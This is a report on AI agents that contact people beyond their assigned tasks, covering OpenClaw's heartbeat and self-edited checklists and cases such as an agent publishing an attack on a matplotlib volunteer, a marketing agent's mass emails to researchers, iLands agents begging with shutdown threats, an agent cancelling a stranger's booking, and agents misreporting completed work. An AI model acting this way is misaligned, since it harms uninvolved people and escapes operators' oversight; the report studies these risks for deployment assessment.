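# Classifying AI agents that interact socially beyond their assigned tasks: autonomy, oversight and deployment risk

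## What counts as social behaviour beyond an agent's assigned task?

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to take actions towards a goal, usually over many steps and without a person approving each one. On its own, a language model can only return text to whoever prompted it. Software around the model turns some of that text into commands that edit a file, run a program or send an email, then feeds the results back to the model, which produces the next step. With notes saved between sessions and accounts on mail and chat services, such a system can keep working for days. "Agent" here means the whole system, not just the model. The same framework can run different models. For example, in *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) ran six agents on the open-source framework OpenClaw, four with Kimi K2.5 and two with Claude Opus.

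Researchers have used the word "agent" in disparate ways since the 1970s, according to Lassiter and Bent's *Defining AI Agents* (2026). Of the two companies they quote, OpenAI emphasises completing tasks on a user's behalf, while Anthropic emphasises the model's control over its own process and tools. *ASTELD* (2026), a classification framework for agents, has a more usable test. An agent keeps its state between interactions, plans several steps towards a goal set by a user, calls outside tools to carry them out, and acts without needing approval for every step. Chatbots and ordinary automated scripts fail this test. But the test doesn't cover whom an agent deals with, so an agent can pass whether it writes to strangers or to nobody. Lassiter and Bent measure how agent-like a system is on five dimensions (interaction with an environment, learning, autonomy, goal-directed behaviour and coherence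 over time), which don't single this out either.

In this report, an agent's operator is the person or organisation that sets it up, runs it and can change or stop it. Shapira and colleagues call this the "owner". The provider is the company that supplies the model, and it shapes the agent's behaviour through training but does not run the agent. A third party is anyone the agent deals with who neither runs it nor asked for its services. A volunteer programmer who receives an unsolicited message from somebody else's agent is a third party, but a customer who writes to a shop's support agent is not, because the customer asked for its help.

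### What a deployment category is for

Developers, regulators and operators put AI systems into deployment categories to decide which checks each system gets before and after release. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) bases its categories on task complexity. It defines an agent's level of autonomy as the most complex class of task the agent reliably completes from start to finish, and offers this level as a guide to how much human oversight the agent needs. AI companies' safety frameworks classify systems by danger instead. According to Presgraves (2026) in *The Autonomous Agency Scale*, the 2025 revision of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks biological and chemical, cybersecurity and self-improvement capabilities against set thresholds, and leaves long-range autonomy as a subject for research. An agent that falls below all of these thresholds can still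 cause smaller problems, such as sending large numbers of unwanted emails.

People do check an agent's outgoing messages when they expect it to send them. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) describes a public body whose agent classifies incoming documents, summarises them and emails each one to the responsible unit. In one configuration, an expert had to review the agent's work in a web interface before the email went out, and the agent's narrow access to the document system kept it from changing anything else. The designers could choose those checks because emailing was part of the agent's assigned task. A coding agent has its code tested, but whether anyone reviews its emails depends on whether the category it was placed in covers email.

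### Three kinds of contact

The literature has no agreed terms for contact outside an agent's assigned task, so this section introduces three of its own to compare cases.

An *assigned interaction* is contact with others that is itself the task, such as answering customers or sending documents. An *instrumental interaction* is contact that the operator did not ask for but that serves the assigned task. For example, an agent that has to repair a database might write to the supplier for a missing manual. An *extraneous interaction* is contact that neither is the assigned task nor serves it.

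A workable test of whether contact "serves" the task is whether it would bring the task closer to completion if it went well, even if it didn't go well in practice. The agent's own explanation doesn't settle the matter, because agents' accounts of what they have done can be wrong. Several times in *Agents of Chaos*, an agent reported a task as complete when the state of the computer showed otherwise. An instrumental email can do a good deal of damage and an extraneous post may bother nobody, so the classification doesn't indicate whether contact is harmful.

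### Who receives the message, and what set it off

An assessor would also want to know whether the agent is contacting its operator, other people, or other agents. This largely determines who can be harmed and who can object.

The other is the trigger, meaning what prompts the agent to act. Presgraves's autonomy scale, one of several that rank how far an agent acts without a person directing or approving it, distinguishes four triggers: a user's prompt, a schedule, an event in the environment and the system's internal state. For most current agents, internal state is essentially the notes they have stored. The trigger matters because it points to the control that would have prevented the act. An operator can switch off a timer, filter inputs or clear the notes, but only one of these may help in a given case.

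Stored notes can't start anything by themselves, though; something has to run the model. In OpenClaw that is often a heartbeat, a timer that runs the agent at intervals to check whether anything needs doing. Presgraves judges whether a message written during such a run is scheduled or self-directed by how predictable it is. "Post a quote every hour" is a schedule, because you can predict the result from the rule. If the timer only gives the agent time to run and the content comes from stored state, Presgraves counts the activity as self-directed. This is arguable, and Presgraves has a stake in it, having built one of the six systems that the paper scores. The assessment acknowledges that one of that system's high ratings depends on this distinction. It seems better to record both what triggered the agent and where the content came from, without labelling the message as scheduled or self-directed.

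One trigger can also lead to another. In *Agents of Chaos*, an operator reminded two agents, Doug and Mira, to check their email and handle all replies. Both then posted summaries of their recent activity in a shared chat channel. Doug's next message warned Mira that a researcher's request to move a file, which Mira had carried out, looked like an attempt at manipulation. The operator's prompt started the sequence, but Doug's warning responded to an outside event, Mira's summary. The operator had asked the agents to handle email, and they also discussed security policy, which nobody had requested. That discussion can be called instrumental, since it plausibly protects the operator.

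### A coding agent, step by step

Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix a bug in an open-source library, submit the fix, and answer the reviewers' comments. While working, the agent asks the developer which version of the library to target. It then submits the fix. A volunteer reviewer asks for an extra test, and the agent replies with one. The reviewer then stops responding. Two days later, the agent finds the addresses of two of the reviewer's colleagues and emails them, asking them to approve the fix. When it is later reactivated with nothing left to do, it follows a link it saved earlier, registers on a forum for agents, and posts a complaint about slow reviewers.

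| Act | Kind of contact | Addressee | What woke the agent | Where the content came from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks which version to target | Instrumental | Operator | The developer's prompt | The task |
| Answers the review comment | Assigned | Other people | An outside event, the comment | The comment and the code |
| Emails the reviewer's colleagues | Instrumental | Other people | A schedule | A stored note that the fix is still waiting |
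| Joins a forum and complains | Extraneous | Other agents | A schedule | A saved link and notes on the review |

Small changes in the facts can move an act to another row. The forum post would have been instrumental if the agent had gone there to ask why its test kept failing, and assigned if the developer had told it to join. The email to the colleagues is instrumental however rude it is. It is probably the worst of the four acts, because it pressures two people who had nothing to do with the matter on behalf of someone they have never met. Anyone looking only for behaviour unrelated to the task would miss it.

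### Where the line is hard to draw

The developer in that example wrote a narrow instruction, but many operators give broader ones, such as "do marketing for my app". Posting about the app is surely part of that job. So, perhaps, is writing to journalists, arguing with a critic, or joining a forum and making friends there in case it helps sales later. A sensible test is whether the operator, shown the act beforehand, would have recognised it as marketing, though two assessors will sometimes disagree. If marketing included every contact that might someday sell a copy, no act would be extraneous. Limiting it to acts the operator listed would rule out all initiative, because the operator listed none, even though they delegated the role precisely to get some initiative.

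OpenAI and Anthropic both advise developers to start with the simplest solution and keep agents for open-ended tasks, as *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary* (2026) reports, so agents tend to be given the jobs with the vaguest limits. *What LLM Agents Say When No One Is Watching* (2026) predicts that they will represent people and organisations, and nearly all of a representative's contact with others is part of the job. The practical remedy is to set some limits on the role in advance. *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary* lists rate limits, approval gates and reversible actions among the constraints a team can write down before deployment, and it treats irreversible or high-stakes actions as a reason not to use an agent at all. Even an email to a stranger, which takes little effort to send, can't be reliably recalled.

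A different difficulty arises when operators tell their agents to socialise. Moltbook, a forum in the style of Reddit, opened to AI agents in late January 2026. According to *When Agents Talk* (2026), agents' behaviour there follows text files written by people, including rules for posting and engagement and a persona file, which tells an agent who it is and how to behave. If an operator sets up an agent to post on Moltbook, posting is an assigned interaction, even if the posts are strange and no one dictated them. Much of what made Moltbook famous falls into this class, unlike the case of an agent that was set up to write code and joined a forum anyway.

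If a person with no connection to the operator tells an agent to email someone, the email is extraneous, because the assigned task is still the one the operator set. Shapira and colleagues found that their agents had no reliable way of telling whom they served, and tended to satisfy whoever was speaking most urgently, recently or coercively. Some carried out file operations for such outsiders, even when the request served no interest of the operator's. The trigger column therefore has to record whose prompt the agent acted on, not just that a person gave one.

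### "Social" as a description of conduct

This report uses a deliberately minimal definition of "social", under which an agent behaves socially if it addresses a message to someone. Holtz (2026), in *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph*, looks for sustained, mutual exchange, measured by how often replies go both ways and how long threads last. In Moltbook's first three and a half days, 93.5% of comments drew no reply, and Holtz leaves open whether the agents were imitating human interaction or had a different kind of their own. *LLM-enabled Social Agents* (2026) is stricter still, requiring a social agent to enact a role based on values, relationships and commitments, so fluent language alone does not qualify. Both definitions are reasonable for studying society, but they are too narrow for deployment decisions. They would exclude an unwanted email that nobody answers, which is exactly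 what an assessor wants to catch.

The thin meaning also implies nothing about feelings or consciousness. People who write about agents use words like "refused", "believed" and "complained" because the alternatives are clumsy. Shapira and colleagues state that such words in their paper refer strictly to observable behaviour and to what the agents reported, and the same holds here. Astral Codex Ten's *Moltbook*, a blog essay on the forum's first weekend, illustrates this approach. Suppose an agent posts that it hates working on its operator's cryptocurrency site. An observer can check whether it really is working on such a site and whether, given a choice of projects the next day, it avoids cryptocurrency. If it does, "the agent is annoyed by the project" is a fair summary of its conduct, whether or not it feels anything.

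### A new kind of deployment, or a timer and a prompt?

Observers disagree about how much humans direct the agents on Moltbook. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) describes the platform as a society with no human users in the loop. An MIT Technology Review article, quoted in Schneier on Security's *On Moltbook* (2026), calls the agents' posts "more puppetry than autonomy". The article cites Cobus Greyling of Kore.ai, a firm that builds agents for businesses, who says that nothing happens there without explicit human direction.

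Those who see something new point to scale and to what happens between agents. In *Into the mist*, Clark (2026), who works at Anthropic, calls Moltbook the first "agent ecology" to combine scale with the messiness of the real world. Most earlier demonstrations had involved tens or perhaps hundreds of agents. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) argues that groups of separately designed agents develop dynamics that no one could predict from the properties of a single agent. Its analysis of over 4 million posts and 19 million comments found many of the statistical regularities of human communities. This finding is weaker support than it seems because, as Holtz points out, such regularities turn up in many networks that have nothing social about them.

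The sceptics have a simple mechanism on their side. A person writes the persona, a timer runs the model, and the model produces the sort of text that people write on forums. Shared themes need no shared purpose: as Fortune (2026) notes, a post about robot consciousness becomes part of the input of the other bots that read it. The laboratory evidence also leans this way. People initiated most of the actions in *Agents of Chaos*, and the agents very rarely used their timers to pursue a goal unprompted, even under instructions to act autonomously. They asked for directions instead. (Faulty scheduling software may explain part of this.)

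Greyling's "nothing" is still too strong. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) studied the timing of posts by 9,838 accounts and classed 15.3% of the accounts as regular enough to suggest an agent running on its timer and 54.8% as irregular enough to suggest a person stepping in, with the rest in between. Li traces the most famous posts largely to human influence but warns against dismissing the whole affair as fabrication. A regular rhythm shows that nobody interrupted the timer, but somebody still set it and wrote the persona.

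Inspectors should look at the operator's instructions if the sceptics are right, but if Clark is right, even reading every operator's instructions could miss what arises when the agents interact. The volunteer reviewer's colleagues received the email in either case, so the sceptical reading doesn't justify leaving outgoing messages out of a deployment category.

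## How does an agent come to contact someone when nobody told it to?

The coding agent in the last section emailed two strangers while nobody was giving it instructions. It needed only a timer that ran the model and text files that carried its notes from one run to the next. OpenClaw is a good system for studying how this works because its code and default files are public and many of the best-known cases involve it, including the agents on Moltbook and those in *Agents of Chaos*.

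OpenClaw's default instructions have changed a good deal since its first release, so two OpenClaw agents from different months may have started with different rules about contacting people. The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger released the software in November 2025 as Warelay. He renamed it several times, including to Clawdbot and then to Moltbot, which he adopted after trademark complaints from Anthropic. It became OpenClaw on 30 January 2026. In February Steinberger announced that he was joining OpenAI and that a foundation would look after the project. Version 2.0 came out on 30 August.

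### What the model reads before it acts

OpenClaw's central program, the gateway, runs continuously on the operator's computer or on a rented server. It connects a model the operator chooses to chat services such as Discord, to stored memory and to tools that execute commands. When a message arrives, the gateway sends it to the model with a set of text files, and the model returns either a reply or a command for the gateway to run. One such round, including all its commands, is called a turn.

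Shapira and colleagues list the files that the model received on every turn in the version they used. AGENTS.md holds the operating instructions, SOUL.md the persona, and HEARTBEAT.md a short checklist for background runs. Other files hold the agent's name, facts about the operator, and notes on local tools. All of them are plain text, which the model reads but may not follow. For example, the notes on tools don't change which tools the agent can use.

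The agent's memory also consists of what it has written to disk. It adds running notes to a daily log and keeps lasting facts and decisions in a separate file, MEMORY.md, which OpenClaw loads only in private conversations with the operator. When a conversation grows too long for the model, OpenClaw runs a silent turn that prompts the agent to save what matters before the software compresses the rest. The daily logs apparently don't load automatically. Under the default instructions, the agent is supposed to read them itself, so it can miss yesterday's notes if it fails to do so. Shapira and colleagues found memory between sessions fairly unreliable.

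### Turns that no person starts

The heartbeat fires every 30 minutes by default, or every hour with some Anthropic logins, which makes up to 48 turns a day without anyone asking. Each time, the gateway sends the model a fixed prompt as an ordinary user message. *MacAgentBench* (2026), a test of agents on Mac computers, reproduces one version of the prompt. The agent is to read HEARTBEAT.md, follow it strictly, leave old tasks from earlier chats alone, and answer HEARTBEAT_OK if nothing needs attention. OpenClaw discards that answer, so no message appears in the chat.

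Scheduled jobs, which programmers call cron jobs, run at a set time, such as seven every morning or twenty minutes from now. They can run in a session separate from the main conversation and send their results to a particular channel. An agent can set up future work for itself by adding a line to the checklist or creating a job.

Heartbeats normally run inside the main conversation, but the chat window doesn't display the prompt or the commands that follow it. As *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution* (2026) points out, whatever the agent reads during a heartbeat can still enter that conversation and affect the agent's later actions. An operator may therefore get an answer influenced by a web page they never saw.

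### One cycle

In another version of the coding agent example, the agent's fix is waiting for review on GitHub, a site where programmers share and discuss code. This time the reviewer answers, and the developer has put "check GitHub for mentions" on the checklist.

1. At 14:00 the timer fires. The gateway gathers the persona, the operating instructions, the checklist and the recent conversation, adds the heartbeat prompt, and sends everything to the model.
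2. The model returns a command that fetches new mentions. The gateway runs it and passes back the result, a comment from the reviewer: "No time for this, sorry. Maybe someone else on the team."
3. The model writes a polite reply and a command to post it. Unless the developer has set up an approval step, the reply goes out at once.
4. The agent records the exchange in its daily log and adds a line to HEARTBEAT.md: "Find another reviewer."
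5. It ends the turn with HEARTBEAT_OK, which OpenClaw discards. The developer's chat shows nothing.
6. At 14:30 the timer fires again. The checklist now has two lines, and the model looks up two of the reviewer's colleagues and emails them.

The reviewer's "maybe" became an instruction at step 4. The rule to follow the checklist strictly then applied to a line the agent wrote itself. The developer never mentioned the colleagues, and would have to open the checklist or session records to find out why they received an email.

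### From a task loop to social conduct

Whether the loop produces messages depends largely on the text in the files. The same loop could check a server all day without writing to anyone. In a note on a December 2025 change to OpenClaw's *AGENTS.md* (2025), Steinberger set the goal that new agents should check in two to four times a day, "not just HEARTBEAT_OK". The January default prompt in OpenClaw's *Heartbeat (Gateway)* (2026) included instructions for the agent to consider outstanding tasks and occasionally check up on its human during the day.

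By July 2026, OpenClaw's default *AGENTS.md* listed social mentions among the things to check on a heartbeat. Its reasons for reaching out included having found something interesting and having said nothing for more than eight hours, so the agent was meant to send a message even when it had nothing to report. These rules mostly concern messages to the operator. The same file required the agent to ask before sending emails, tweets or public posts.

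That care depends on how the model reads a text file. *Governance Architecture for Autonomous Agent Systems* (2026), which examined OpenClaw's code as of early March, calls limits written in SOUL.md a soft constraint and recommends fixed permission checks when the agent calls a tool. An operator can also cancel the rule with one sentence, perhaps without noticing.

The operator of MJ Rathbun, an OpenClaw agent that published an attack on a volunteer who had turned down its code, seems to have given it a broad role and left most replies to it. *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), in the AI Incident Database, reproduces the operator's account. The operator says the agent's open-ended role was to find bugs in scientific software, fix them and submit the fixes. It was also to create its own reminders for almost everything, including checking mentions, and to blog frequently about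 its work. When it reported a comment, the operator usually answered along the lines of "you respond, dont ask me". That instruction makes sense for questions about code, but it also covers every later reply to a critic. The operator claims not to have seen the attack before it was published. The account is anonymous and unverified, but the set-up it describes would be easy to reproduce.

Persona text probably affects what an agent writes more than whether it writes. MJ Rathbun's file described the agent as a "programming God" and included an instruction not to stand down. One case can't show how much such lines contributed, because the open role, the reminders and the instruction to respond were also present.

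It is also unclear who wrote them. OpenClaw's *SOUL.md template* encourages the agent to update its persona as it learns who it is, as long as it tells the user. AGENTS.md similarly directs the agent to record lessons in its own operating instructions. Because both files load at every turn, one edit also affects conversations unrelated to what prompted it. An agent could read a quarrel on a forum, write down that it should hold its ground, and apply that lesson to a code reviewer the next day. MJ Rathbun had spent time on Moltbook, and the agent's operator could not say when two of the combative lines had appeared.

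At least part of MJ Rathbun's SOUL.md may have come from a stock prompt. A personality guide from OpenClaw offers a prompt to paste into an agent to make it rewrite SOUL.md with strong opinions and no more "it depends". MJ Rathbun's file has a passage in nearly the same words. If the passage came from that prompt, it is poor evidence that an agent's character drifted through experience.

Outside platforms can add to the checklist too. According to *Form Without Function* (2026), a study of the forum Moltbook, OpenClaw agents connect to the forum through a skill, an installable file of instructions. The skill has the agent add an item to its heartbeat that tells it to fetch a file from Moltbook's server every 30 minutes and follow it. That file encourages agents to take part and to "be the friend who shows up". After someone installs the skill, the people who run the forum write part of the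 agent's checklist and can change it without asking the operator.

Some software also prompts an agent to continue after it has stopped. In Hermes, another program for running agents, an operator can set a recurring prompt. According to Nous Research's *Session Heartbeats (/heartbeat)*, the prompt fires whenever the session is idle and the interval has passed. It arrives as a normal user message in the same conversation. The documentation's example, checking a deployment and reporting meaningful changes, is harmless. A vaguer prompt, such as "keep going", gives an agent that has finished its task a reason to look for something else to do.

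OpenClaw's *AGENTS.md template*, in its version after 2.0, similarly requires the main agent to keep an objective open and remain responsible for resuming it if a helper process comes back blocked. If the work is blocked because a person hasn't answered, resuming it may well mean writing to them again, or to somebody else.

### How often agents do this on their own

Shapira and colleagues were surprised by how seldom the agents in *Agents of Chaos* used these mechanisms unprompted. An agent that needed an email account, for instance, could have written the intermediate steps into HEARTBEAT.md or a scheduled job and worked through them over several runs. Instead, one agent, Ash, needed about a day of human help to get email working, and it sent its first messages to other lab members at the researchers' request.

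Faulty software probably doesn't fully explain why the team saw no self-directed planning without explicit instructions. Scheduled tasks often failed to fire, and people sometimes triggered a heartbeat by hand. But the team upgraded OpenClaw on 10 February, during the study, and still saw no such planning after fixing their set-up. They compare getting autonomous behaviour from these agents to traditional programming, but in ordinary language instead of code.

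*Form Without Function* seems to disagree, claiming that whatever is in the heartbeat loop gets done, but that is too strong because the laboratory's timers often failed. Otherwise, both findings suggest that agents tend to carry out a checklist somebody has given them and seldom start their own. MJ Rathbun also fits this pattern, since it managed its own reminders after its operator had told it to create them. On this evidence, contact that nobody requested usually starts from a standing instruction that somebody did give, and the agent then chooses the occasion, the recipient and the words.

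However, the laboratory evidence covers only two weeks, during which twenty researchers were writing to the agents. Agents that regularly receive messages have less need to find work for themselves than agents whose operators leave them alone.

### OpenClaw 2.0 and newer models

Version 2.0 narrowed what the heartbeat does. The documentation published since the release, OpenClaw's *Heartbeat*, describes proactive behaviour as opt-in. Regular checks of an inbox or calendar now belong in separate jobs, each with its own schedule and history. Alerts go to the operator's private messages by default and never to a group. In the May 2026 version of *Heartbeat*, alerts were not sent anywhere unless the operator chose a destination, so an operator who keeps the defaults is now more likely to hear what the agent found. TechSpot reports that one-time approvals also expire when a job's behaviour changes.

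As in the earlier design, the agent can rewrite its own checklist during a heartbeat, so it can still turn "maybe someone else" into "find another reviewer". The delivery setting controls only where the alert goes, so the agent can still send an email by running a command during the turn.

The rules on contacting outsiders have become looser in one respect. The July files required the agent to ask before sending any email or posting publicly, and the earlier OpenClaw's *SOUL.md template* added that it should ask whenever in doubt about acting externally. The later files require it to check only before outbound actions that the user did not request. This removes a pointless question when the task is narrow, but in an open-ended role the model has to judge what the user requested. A developer who says "get this fix accepted" has arguably asked for emails to the reviewer's colleagues, and an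 agent that reads the instruction that way won't ask before sending them.

Evidence of how agents behave under the new defaults is scarce. Willison (2026), in *11 posts tagged “openclaw”*, quotes an OpenClaw agent from August that had found a flaw in an Australian gym's booking site. By its own account, the agent tested the flaw on the person at the top of a waiting list, cancelling their place and moving its user from fourth to third. This is a single report from before 2.0. The agent was also running Claude Opus 4.6, as were two of the agents in *Agents of Chaos*, so the case can't show a change between models.

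Nobody appears to have repeated the laboratory's observation with OpenClaw 2.0 and a newer model. Repeating it would not be hard. Researchers could give several agents a goal, a working timer and a week without messages, then count the items they add to their own checklists and how many involve writing to someone.

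## What have agents sent to people who never asked to hear from them?

Most of the evidence about unrequested messages from agents comes from the people who received them. A programmer or professor publishes the email, reporters look for the operator, and sometimes the operator answers. The known cases are therefore skewed towards messages strange or annoying enough to share, and can't be used to estimate how often agents write to strangers. Several cases do include the operator's instructions, so a reader can compare the job an agent had with the people it wrote to.

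### The attack on a matplotlib volunteer

MJ Rathbun, the OpenClaw agent whose set-up the last section described, was assigned to find and fix bugs in scientific software. In February 2026 it submitted a change to matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. According to Willison (2026), the change responded to a request for a minor speed improvement, which the project had labelled a good first task. Scott Shambaugh, one of matplotlib's volunteer maintainers, recognised the sender as an AI agent and closed the submission.

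The agent answered Shambaugh in a comment that linked to an article of about 1,100 words on the agent's own blog about his "gatekeeping behavior." The comment ended, "Judge the code, not the coder. Your prejudice is hurting matplotlib." In his posts about the incident, which the AI Incident Database reproduces, Shambaugh says he believes the agent researched him before writing the article, and that the article contained obvious factual errors.

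Shambaugh then collected the account's public activity on GitHub. His forensic post, also in the AI Incident Database, shows activity at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours from Tuesday evening to Friday morning. The agent published the article eight hours into this period and posted an apology later in the same period, but left the article online. The round-the-clock activity makes it unlikely that a person typed everything, though an operator could have sent an instruction at any point. Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction.

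The operator came forward anonymously in mid-February and called the project a social experiment. They had switched the agent between models from several companies so that no single company could see everything it did. They usually told the agent "you respond, dont ask me", which left the replies to it, and they deny ordering the attack. When the agent told them about the negative feedback, they replied only "you should act more professional". The agent kept running for six days after the article appeared, and the operator did not explain why. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* quotes their apology to Shambaugh: "If this 'experiment' personally harmed you, I apologize."

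The persona file encouraged a combative manner. As well as the lines about being a programming god and not standing down, it said "Have strong opinions", "Call things out" and "Champion Free Speech". Under "The Only Real Rule", it banned being an "asshole" and leaking private information, then added "Everything else is fair game." The rule's bans arguably covered the article, but the agent published it anyway. Shambaugh finds the file remarkable mainly because it is so ordinary. Nobody had to trick the model into misbehaving.

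Submitting the code and answering comments on it were assigned interactions. The article is harder to classify. The operator had told the agent to blog frequently and to document its dealings on GitHub, so some post about the rejected fix was part of its assignment. An attack on the person who rejected it is better described as instrumental. If the attack had worked, Shambaugh would have reopened the submission, and the agent posted the link where he would see it.

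Shambaugh spent hours that day writing a reply, hoping to get his own account out before the accusation spread. He was unusually well prepared, since he already knew how OpenClaw agents worked, had removed his personal details from data brokers and had frozen his credit reports. He doubts that the next thousand targets will be ready. According to The Decoder, roughly a quarter of the people who commented on the dispute sided with the agent. The technology site Ars Technica then had to retract an article about the dispute because it included quotations from Shambaugh that an AI tool had made up. That was a reporter's mistake, not the agent's, but it took up more of Shambaugh's time.

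A deployment form would have listed MJ Rathbun as a coding agent, and the checks would have covered its code. An assessor who asked about oversight might even have been reassured, because the operator had wanted the blog partly so that they could read what the agent was doing instead of getting messages from it. But the agent published the attack on that blog, which was the operator's main way of watching it, and the operator could read posts there only once they were public.

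### ColonistOne's letters to researchers

In February 2026, Jack Parnell, a software developer in Norfolk, England, assigned his agent ColonistOne to market The Colony, a social platform for AI agents. The agent ran on a Claude Opus model, kept about 460 notes as memory, and had its own GitHub account and email address. On the Effective Altruism Forum, ColonistOne introduced itself as the platform's chief marketing officer and claimed that The Colony was active on more than 120 other platforms.

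Between 1 June and 3 September the agent sent 2,150 emails, according to Hindustan Times' *Strange new world*, which draws on interviews with Parnell and the agent. About 50 were story pitches to journalists. Almost all the others went to researchers, in fields including ecology and philosophy. By the agent's account, it started each letter from something that had gone wrong in its own work, then asked whether it had just reinvented a result from the recipient's field and, if not, what it should read. iXBT Live's *Нейросеть впервые написала промпт человеку* (2026), a Russian user blog, describes a similar email that the ecologist Achaz von Hardenberg at the University of Pavia received in August. The sender asked whether his formulas for counting wild animals could help find hidden defects in computer code.

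About 60 people replied to ColonistOne, or just under 3%. Some discussed its question or tried to break the agent. Others were angry or told it not to email again. One professor complained to Parnell, who was in charge of the agent, and ColonistOne then emailed the professor to criticise this "escalation strategy".

Some recipients no longer read such mail. The agent ColonistOne described one refusal in *An anti-AI bot just permanently domain-blocked my marketing outreach*, a post under the byline of Colin Easton. It had pitched a story to The Pragmatic Engineer, a large newsletter for software engineers, and the newsletter's own bot replied. The bot cited "an overload of AI-written emails" and said it was blocking every address at the agent's domain. ColonistOne advised other agents that academic addresses were still worth trying because, it said, most universities filter spam without checking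 whether an AI wrote the message. It also said it would now email only people who had contacted it first, a rule it can't have been following between June and September.

Parnell says in his defence that he wanted to give the agent creative freedom in how it did the job. He calls the emailing "rather unexpected" but speaks fondly of the agent, describing it as polite and thorough, and says it has made friends among the academics. The agent defends the emails by saying that each went to one named researcher about that person's work, disclosed that an AI had written it, and sold nothing. It says it sent no more than 50 a day. It leaves recipients to decide whether this was spam, and claims not to have written again to anyone who objected.

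Those practices are polite in a single email, but they do little about the total number sent. Running the agent costs Parnell $80 to $100 a month, so each email cost him less than 15 cents even if the agent did nothing else all summer. If every recipient spent two minutes on the email, that adds up to about 72 hours. Nobody can now find out why the agent stopped. It says its notes record no decision to stop and no instruction from Parnell, and that the session logs from that week no longer exist.

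The story pitches were plainly marketing. The letters to researchers were probably extraneous, since a good answer from an ecologist would not have brought The Colony any users, and Parnell's surprise suggests that he would not have seen them as part of the job. They are about as clear an example of extraneous contact as the public record offers, although one could argue that they served as marketing because they eventually got the platform into the newspapers.

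Someone reviewing a "marketing agent" would look for false advertising and a way to opt out of sales emails, but the letters sold nothing. They might also have assumed the agent was closely supervised, because it has no timer and, by its own account, runs only when Parnell starts a session. Even so, Parnell didn't expect the letters.

### Letters about security and consciousness

Other agents have written to specialists without promoting a product. Bruce Schneier, a security expert with a widely read blog, published the full text of two such emails in *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns* (2026).

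The first came from an agent called Tenner. By its own account, it had a rented server, a cryptocurrency wallet holding $4.75 and 24 hours to turn that into $10. Its rules barred it from borrowing its operator's identity, forging documents, defeating identity checks, or claiming to be human to someone who sincerely asked. At least twenty hours in, it wrote to Schneier, without asking for anything, about the obstacles it had met while trying to open accounts on websites. It had declared itself an AI everywhere, but the sites' filters treated it the same as bots that declared nothing, which gives agents a reason to hide what they are.

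The second agent had surveyed the registration forms of Lemmy, a network of independently run forums, and found 257 sites that required a written application. Eight of them included an instruction meant to catch AI applicants, one of which was written in characters invisible to human readers. The agent said it had applied to none of them. Schneier called the emails "vaguely coherent" and said that plenty of humans also write to him with random security problems.

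Tenner's email was extraneous, because nothing Schneier was likely to do with it would have doubled the wallet. It did little harm beyond taking up some of his time, and it gave him material for a blog post. On paper, though, Tenner would have looked like an experiment that could lose at most $4.75 and the cost of running it. Its rules restricted who it could claim to be, but not who it could write to. The second agent didn't mention its assigned task, so its email can't be classified.

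Researchers who study machine consciousness get many unsolicited emails from AI agents. Fast Company Middle East's *What happens when an AI agent decides to email you* reports that Henry Shevlin, a philosopher at the University of Cambridge, received one in late February with the subject line "A note from an unusual reader". The email, from a system built at Stanford with memory and web access, concerned his recent paper on whether AI models can detect their own consciousness or lack of it. By September, Tom's Guide's *AI agents are now emailing researchers on their own* had reported multiple cases. It quotes the line "This isn't a Turing test scenario", a reference to the test in which a machine tries to pass as human. In *Ass-Kissing AI Agents Are Disrupting My Life*, the science writer Horgan (2026) writes that he was not flattered by an email from an agent named Wren.

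This report's term "extraneous" is hard to apply to agents like these, because an interaction can be extraneous only if the agent has an assigned task. If someone gives an agent memory and web access mainly to see what it will do, writing to a philosopher is as much its task as anything else. An assessor also couldn't tell from a description such as "personal experiment" who might hear from the agent. One email of this kind is a very small burden on its recipient, but few people work on machine consciousness, so agents that search for experts on it will keep finding the same people.

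### Forty emails in a week

Koebler (2026) reports in *AI Agent Platform Reinvents Spam, Floods Inboxes Worldwide* that Jeff Sebo, who works on AI consciousness and ethics at New York University, received about 40 emails in roughly a week from 9 September. All came from agents on a platform called iLands, some within half an hour of each other. Nearly every email began with his research, and most went on to ask for a donation or offer work for pay.

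iLands opened to the public on 27 July 2026. Users create an AI character with its own identity, memory, goals and assets, and the platform lets it act on the internet. The agents sell services, and their earnings can pay for the computing they need to keep running. By 25 September iLands was claiming more than 81,000 active agents, according to Mint's *AI bots are flooding researchers with requests for data, money and collaboration* (2026), which relays a report in Nature.

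Koebler and a colleague at 404 Media, a technology news site, received unsolicited emails from AI agents. One offered to fact-check an article for $20. Another claimed to be watching surveillance cameras left open on the internet and offered to describe what they showed for a fee. A third offered to explain what an AI agent is. Several said that business was bad and pitched that as a news story. Three more emails arrived while the journalists were writing their article.

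Some agents have pressured people for money. Mint reports that one offered Toby Walsh, an AI researcher in Sydney, an AI-generated portrait for $20 and described the payment as vital to its survival. *AI Has Learned to Panhandle* (Tangermann, 2026) describes agents that warned they would be shut down without the money, and some that pretended to be children. Another agent asked Adrian Barnett of Queensland University of Technology for his data on research papers that might be fraudulent. It identified itself as an AI and promised not to share the data. Barnett refused because the data was sensitive and he couldn't know where it would end up.

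The founder of iLands, Kaixin Tang, publicly apologised to Sebo and wrote that the company's review had found "no platform directive or human orchestration behind these emails". That may well be true, but it does little to excuse the company. iLands built a platform where an agent's earnings pay for its running costs, gave the agents email, and let tens of thousands of them look for customers, so nobody had to order the emails. Co-founder Lijin Chen said the company had not expected agents to seek research collaborations, and conceded that it couldn't guarantee that agents would never behave maliciously.

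Requests for paid work on iLands are assigned interactions, or close to it, because the platform exists for selling services. The emails that only asked Sebo a question, such as one about AI embodiment, look extraneous. The distinction would not have helped him much, because he had to deal with both kinds.

An assessor who examined one iLands agent at a time would probably have missed the problem. If forty agents each looked for an expert on AI welfare, found Sebo, and sent him one courteous email, none would exceed a limit on its own outgoing mail. If one in a hundred of the platform's agents wrote to one stranger a day, together they would send about 810 emails daily, compared with ColonistOne's average of 23. iLands has since added an unsubscribe link that can stop all its agents from writing to a person. Tang also listed "cross-agent deduplication" among the controls under review, which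 would presumably keep several agents from approaching the same person.

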